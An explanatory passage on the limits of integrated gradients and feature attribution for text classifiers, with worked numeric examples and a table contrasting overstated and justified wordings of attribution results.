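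Completeness alone can force two models to get the same score even when they respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose each model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while Model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls back to 1. Both outputs change by 1 overall, so completeness requires integrated gradients to give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But if both slopes continue past 1, increasing the input slightly would raise A's output and lower B's, so no rule that uses only the score can distinguish the two models.

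In both models, a score of 1 correctly describes the change from the baseline, so the theorem doesn't show that the scores are wrong. It concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it also doesn't show that integrated gradients fails on every trained network. For a linear model, for example, the score divided by the distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly. The plain gradient shows how the output responds to very small changes, and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can show how it responds to larger ones. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images, so the size of the problem for BERT classifiers is unknown.

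The theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores, not whether two methods agree. Two copies of the same program would agree perfectly, but a user still couldn't distinguish A from B using their scores. Some accounts therefore overstate the result, including *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which describes it as making disagreement among methods mathematically unavoidable.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that adding up one score per input can't represent even some very simple functions of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring groups of inputs together can help. For text, that is a reason to test phrases such as "not bad" as a unit.

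### Wording that a score justifies

A score should come with the comparison that produced it. Suppose that the probability of "positive" rises by 0.50 from the baseline to "I love you, I like you", and that "love" contributes 0.19 of this. Several common statements go further than that number allows:

| Overstatement | Better wording |
|---|---|
| "The model decided because of 'love'." | "Compared with [PAD] tokens, integrated gradients assigned 'love' 0.19 of the 0.50 rise in the probability of 'positive'." |
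| "Without 'love', the label would have changed." | "Replacing 'love' with [MASK] lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.80", after running that test. |
| "The model ignored [CLS]." | "The baseline kept [CLS], so its score was zero by construction." |
| "The libraries agree, so the explanation is right." | "Both libraries give the same scores with the same settings." |

To claim that a classifier gave a label because of a particular word, we need to test it on a text with that word changed. If it returns "positive" for "I love you, I like you" and "negative" for "I hate you, I like you", we can fairly say that replacing "love" with "hate" changed the label. This doesn't show that "love" was the only reason for the original label, since changing "like" might have the same effect.

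A score also describes the classifier, not the subject of the text. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many attribution methods, including integrated gradients, give non-zero scores to inputs that have no statistical relation to the correct answer. Suppose one input is the answer plus background noise, and another is the noise alone. A good model subtracts the second from the first. If the answer is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives them scores of 3 and −2. The −2 is correct because the model uses the noise, even though the noise has no statistical relation to the answer. Similarly, a negative score for "film" is evidence that the word lowered this classifier's output relative to the baseline, not that bad reviews use the word more often.
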